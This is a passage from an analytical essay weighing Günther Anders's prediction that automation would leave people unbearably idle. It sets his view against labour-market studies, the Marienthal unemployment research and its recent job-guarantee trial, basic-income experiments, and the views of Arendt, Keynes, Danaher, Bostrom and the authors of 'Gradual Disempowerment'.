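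*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours by 2024, although many of the workers used them. Neither study found the economy-wide loss of jobs that Günther Anders expected, but both cover only the first few years of such systems.

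### People counted as surplus

Anders regarded the unemployment of the early 1930s as one of the main causes of National Socialism, and feared what a worse wave might bring. He names Auschwitz as a possible model for dealing with surplus people. Both the unofficial translation of the book and the English version of Schandl's article include a bracketed remark that the killing made no economic sense at the time, and Anders seems to fear that next time it might appear to make sense. His Molussian story has the same point, since the authorities there kill the workers who occupy the factories and leave the machinery intact.

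The historical link is real but less direct than he suggests. Gary King, Ori Rosen and colleagues (2008) found in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists. The Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had been hurt by the slump but were at little risk of unemployment. The regime did not murder Jews because they were out of work, and by the late 1930s it was short of labour. A closer precedent for what Anders feared is the killing of disabled people from 1939, which Nazi officials justified partly by calling their victims "useless eaters".

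The economic models suggest how people might lose protection, though nothing in them points to murder. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers could then no longer use the threat of a strike. Thompson and colleagues add that great inequality between workers and the owners of AI systems could give the shareholders of AGI firms overwhelming political power. Workers might then not receive even what their labour is worth, and would depend on transfers they had little power to demand.

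## Could people bear a life without work?

Anders argues that a life without work would be "hellish" even if nobody's standard of living fell. Earlier reformers had asked how to share the fruits of labour fairly. Anders thinks the question now is how to make the consequences of not working bearable, and he admits he has no answer.

Anders's generation had believed that free time and freedom were the same thing. Marx had called a shorter working day the basic condition of freedom, but Anders says this now sounds like a statement from another era. In the 1979 introduction he rewrites the curse in Genesis that Adam must earn his bread by the sweat of his brow. The new curse is to sit on a sofa and watch television, open-mouthed, for the rest of one's life. Anders finds ridiculous the idea that popular education could keep millions of people busy from morning to night, and he does not believe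 that entertainment, sport or sex could either.

### The pleasure of effort

Without work, people would miss the *voluptas laborandi*, Latin for the pleasure of working. Anders means a pleasure in the effort itself, which people often fail to notice because the effort also tires them. He considers this pleasure indispensable.

Anders denies that this amounts to a work ethic, which he describes as the belief that only those who earn their living deserve to live. He rejects that belief. His claim is about what people can stand. A person might fully deserve a comfortable income without working and still be miserable, because nobody can keep himself amused around the clock.

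Anders says it would be bold to claim that the workers of 1977 missed the drudgery of the past. He expects the longing to become overwhelming only later, when their great-grandchildren look back on the assembly line as the good old days. But he thinks he can already see it beginning in sport.

### Sport as a substitute

About twenty years before he wrote the essay, Anders asked the worker in Marl what he usually did in the evening. "Naturally, football," the man replied, without looking away from his green light, and twice a week, naturally, he lifted weights. Anders stresses the repeated "naturally". The man's job demanded no exertion, so he sought it after work. Anders calls this a new division of labour. The old one divided a job among several people, while the new one separates effort from the job entirely, so the worker has to exert himself in his own time.

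Competition has moved in the same way, from the factory to the sports field. Machines set the pace in a factory, so workers can hardly compete with one another, and piece rates do little to change this. Anders calls sport "competition for the people", after Marx's remark that religion is the opium of the people. Solidarity has moved too, from the workshop to the football team or the cycling club. Sometimes the employer provides the ground. Even television viewers can share in this solidarity. But people feel it as supporters of a team, not as proletarians, so it doesn't threaten anyone in power. Anders sees some truth in a Molussian saying that sports are counterrevolutionary.

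Anders does concede that in sport a runner or a swimmer is completely at one with what he is doing, which a worker on the assembly line cannot be.

One man's hobbies are weak evidence for a theory of sport, and the region's history is evidence against this one. Schalke 04, the most famous football club in the area around Marl, developed among coal miners, who already had plenty of physical effort and solidarity at work. Light and lonely jobs may lead some people to go to the gym, but football was popular among workers long before automation.

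### The double unfreedom

Anders thinks that people seem free in both work and leisure but are free in neither. Work seems free because it has become easy, but a man who presses buttons on command is no freer than one who digs on command. Leisure seems free because people choose their hobbies, but they choose from what manufacturers offer, and manufacturers offer whatever makes up for the kind of work people do. In Anders's view, someone who goes surfing or spear-fishing on holiday is an employee of the firms that sell the equipment. He describes the television screen as the assembly line of leisure because viewers have to consume at its pace. He calls this lack of freedom in both work and leisure the "existential lie of the epoch" because it passes for freedom.

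In the chapter *Conditio humana II* of *Die Welt als Vernichtungslager*, Dries (2012) connects this with Anders's reading of *Waiting for Godot*. Beckett's two tramps play at leaving or helping but never do either. In the same way, people whose jobs have no visible purpose spend their evenings playing at work.

The argument goes too far, because a clerk who sits all day and walks home through the park is reacting to his job but still choosing to walk. Schandl objects that Anders sees athletes only as competitors and ignores that moderate exercise is good for the body. Hannah Arendt was more relaxed about leisure. Dries quotes her as saying that she had nothing against the entertainment industry as long as it only entertained, and that she had enjoyed *My Fair Lady* very much.

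Anders also believes that politicians can use the emotions of sport. In his view, people already feel real solidarity and enmity. Sport directs these feelings at harmless objects and makes them stronger, and a demagogue can then turn them against a political enemy. Anders says that the roars at Goebbels's speeches were first tried out at football grounds, and he finds it fitting that the Nazis held their most famous rallies in the Berlin Sportpalast. Their use of the building is weak evidence, since it was one of the city's largest halls and other parties met there too. Anders doesn't show that football supporters were more willing than other people to shout for war.

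Anders did not expect sport to contain the frustration forever. In 1977, the year the Red Army Faction murdered a West German prosecutor, a banker and the head of the employers' association, he predicted that future terrorists would attack large industrial plants. He thought small groups were already turning to violence because their lives seemed meaningless, or to prove to themselves that they existed. He feared that the masses would do the same as automation advanced.

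In Anders's story of Molussia, the unemployed storm the automated factories in "leisure strikes" against their compulsory freedom. Unlike ordinary strikers, they stop production by insisting on work, since the factories have no place for manual labour and raw materials pile up outside. The police never end the revolts for good, and the society collapses.

### Are people made for work?

All this rests on the premise that human beings are by nature made for work. Schandl replies that Anders confuses having no job with having nothing to do. People without jobs can still be busy, and in Schandl's view they begin to control their own time only when nobody can make them do a particular task. He adds that the German word *Arbeit* makes the confusion easier because it covers both "labour" and "work". He also turns Anders's own words against him, quoting his remark to a devotee of the work ethic that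 work had existed for only a short part of human history, which, if true, means that people cannot be made for it.

Schandl is a little unfair, because Anders does mention other things people might do but doubts they would be enough. Figures from the United States give some support to both men. In *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis used diaries from 2003 to 2010 to see what Americans did with the hours of paid work they lost in the slump. About half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. But about 30 per cent went to unpaid work at home, and people also spent more time on childcare, education and their health.

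The premise also conflicts with Anders's own philosophy. He took the phrase about essence from Husserl, and apologises for it in a note because other philosophers had used it for conservative purposes. In his early essays he had argued that human beings have no fixed essence. Bolin (2024), in *Unworldliness*, explains the idea by comparing humans with animals. An animal is born into a world that has what it needs, but no particular world suits human beings, so they have to make one and can always make a different one. On this view, people are artificial by nature and have no other nature. Dries recognises that Anders later changed his position and, like the young Marx, treated work as an essential need. Dries suggests that "activities" could replace "work", as long as the word means more than the modern substitutes for doing something.

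That would make part of the claim defensible. According to the early theory, people find no world ready for them and must make things, so they need productive activity. But the theory doesn't imply that this activity has to be strenuous, let alone a job. And if people can change as much as the young Anders believed, those who grew up without jobs might never miss them.

### Arendt and Keynes

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt distinguishes three activities that Anders runs together. Labour keeps people alive and has to begin again every day, work produces lasting things such as tables and houses, and in action people speak and act together in public. She believed that modern society had reduced almost everything to labour, because people now regard whatever they do as a way of making a living. She therefore warned that workers who ran out of labour would no longer know the higher activities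 that made freedom worth having, and would fill the time by consuming.

Dries says that this agrees exactly with Anders's view of the future. Both describe the same danger, but they explain it differently. In Arendt's account, people have forgotten how to do things their ancestors could do and might presumably learn again, whereas Anders thinks they suffer because a permanent human need goes unmet. Arendt came closer to him in thinking that labour had a happiness of its own, which lay in the alternation of toil and rest, and that modern life had upset the balance.

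John Maynard Keynes had raised the problem much earlier and more cheerfully. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and the struggle for subsistence would be over. He too felt some dread, because people had trained themselves for too long to strive and not to enjoy. He saw a bad omen in the bored wives of rich men, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them. But he thought these habits could change over a few generations. Meanwhile, people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would satisfy "the old Adam" in most of us.

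Sharing out the work is at least an answer to the question Anders leaves open, but nobody has yet tried it on the scale Keynes had in mind. Incomes have risen roughly as Keynes expected, but full-time workers in rich countries still put in more than twice his fifteen hours a week.

### Marienthal, then and now

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel (1933) described a whole community without work in *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*. Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, had depended on a single textile factory that closed in the slump. In the winter of 1931–32 the researchers compiled records on all 478 families, asked villagers to fill in time sheets and observed how fast they walked down the main street.

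They found that people with unlimited free time did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by half between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free. The men walked more slowly than the women, kept stopping, and could barely account for their mornings. The women still had housework, which gave their days some order. This fits Schandl's distinction, because the women had lost their jobs but still had things to do. Yet many wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the money.

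The villagers were also very poor. The researchers sorted families by their state of mind and compared their average monthly incomes per person. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings, the resigned 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. The despairing and apathetic families were the poorest, so the study cannot show how much of the damage came from the lack of work rather than from poverty.

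Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, note that Lazarsfeld and a colleague reviewed more than a hundred studies of unemployment in 1938 and concluded that it led to apathy rather than political radicalisation. This counts against Anders's prediction of mass violence. It counts less against his view in 1933, reported by Dries, that the unemployed felt an impotent rage that others could exploit.

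Kasy and Lehner's own study took place in the same municipality. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, education and health, and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared the 31 people who had started early with the 31 who were still preparing to start work. They also surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Most of the guaranteed jobs were in a new social enterprise, where people renovated furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents, for the minimum wage of about 1,500 euros a month. Taking a job was voluntary, and nobody who was offered one turned it down.

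The early starters were better off financially. They also had more structure to their day, more activity and social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others, which Jahoda, building on the 1933 study, had identified as the hidden benefits of employment. The gains had barely faded a year later. The accepted version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) puts the cost of the programme at 237 euros per participant per month and the rise in participants' income at 102 euros. An extra 102 euros can hardly explain why someone's day has more structure, so the trial comes much closer than the original study to separating the loss of work from the loss of money.

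The trial does not separate the effects of work from those of social standing. People in the second group, who were still waiting to start work, already reported more well-being, status and social inclusion than the unemployed in the other towns. This comparison was not randomised, and the second group had just begun their training, but it suggests that the prospect of a respectable job does some good before the work begins. The trial also did not test Anders's claim about effort. Jobs usually provide structure, company, purpose and recognition, but other institutions might provide them too.

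### Retirement and basic income

Retired people have no job either, but few people think less of them for it. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people into retirement. Those who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied with their lives as before. Those who retired from unemployment became considerably more satisfied, although they had no more work than before. The researchers attribute this to a change of identity, because pensioners, unlike unemployed people, are not expected to work.

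This result separates the loss of work from the loss of standing more clearly than the others do, and it goes against Anders. If people were unhappy because they lacked effort, a change of label would not help them. Anders could reply that most pensioners have a working life behind them, and that a man of 25 who never expects to have a job is in a different position. No study has yet followed a generation of such people.

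*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), also by Kasy and Lehner and published by Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, discusses the job guarantee alongside a German trial of basic income. The trial paid people 1,200 euros a month for three years with no conditions. Recipients reported better mental health, more satisfaction with life and a greater sense of purpose, and they spent more time with friends. The payments had almost no effect on whether they had a job, though a few seem to have moved to part-time work. Several trials in the United States and Canada found weaker effects on mental health or none, perhaps because the payments were less generous or less predictable. Anders might have welcomed the finding that people with an unconditional income keep working, but giving up a career for three years of payments would have been rash. Because the recipients kept working, the trial cannot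 show how they would have coped without work.

### Games, utopia and power

Some philosophers who write about AI regard the end of work as an opportunity. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), accepts that human beings are becoming obsolete, in the sense that machines will leave them little useful to do. He defines work as activity that people perform for economic reward, which avoids Anders's confusion, and argues that such work is bad for most people and getting worse. He favors a "virtual utopia" in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits of no great consequence. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

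The weightlifter from Marl does that. Danaher considers this a good way to live, while Anders considers it a poor substitute for work. They disagree partly about whether an achievement can satisfy people when nothing depends on it. The football supporters Anders describes suggest that it can, since they care intensely about something of no practical importance.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom goes further than either of them. He imagines technology so advanced that it makes jobs and most leisure activities pointless. Nobody would need to lift weights if a drug could give them the same muscles. Bostrom still finds several things that could make such a life worthwhile, including pleasure, activities people value for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or take over from their culture. He also considers changing the human mind so that people no longer feel bored. The *voluptas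 laborandi* would then be another need that technology could satisfy or remove. Anders would probably have seen this as one more case of people adapting themselves to their machines.

Bostrom deliberately assumes that humanity has solved its political problems, including the fair distribution of wealth. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these political problems are the ones to worry about. States and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can take over enough of these roles, states and companies will have less reason to serve those interests, even if no AI system tries to seize power. People might then gradually lose their influence and be unable to win it back.

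A basic income would not necessarily prevent this. Kasy and Lehner argue that it strengthens workers because they can afford to refuse a bad job, but a refusal, like a strike, is no threat to an employer who doesn't need them. Anders doubted that the welfare state would survive, so it is odd that he called the question of fair shares out of date. The German pensioners could bear life without work, but they had a secure income and a respected place in society, which a population without jobs would also need.
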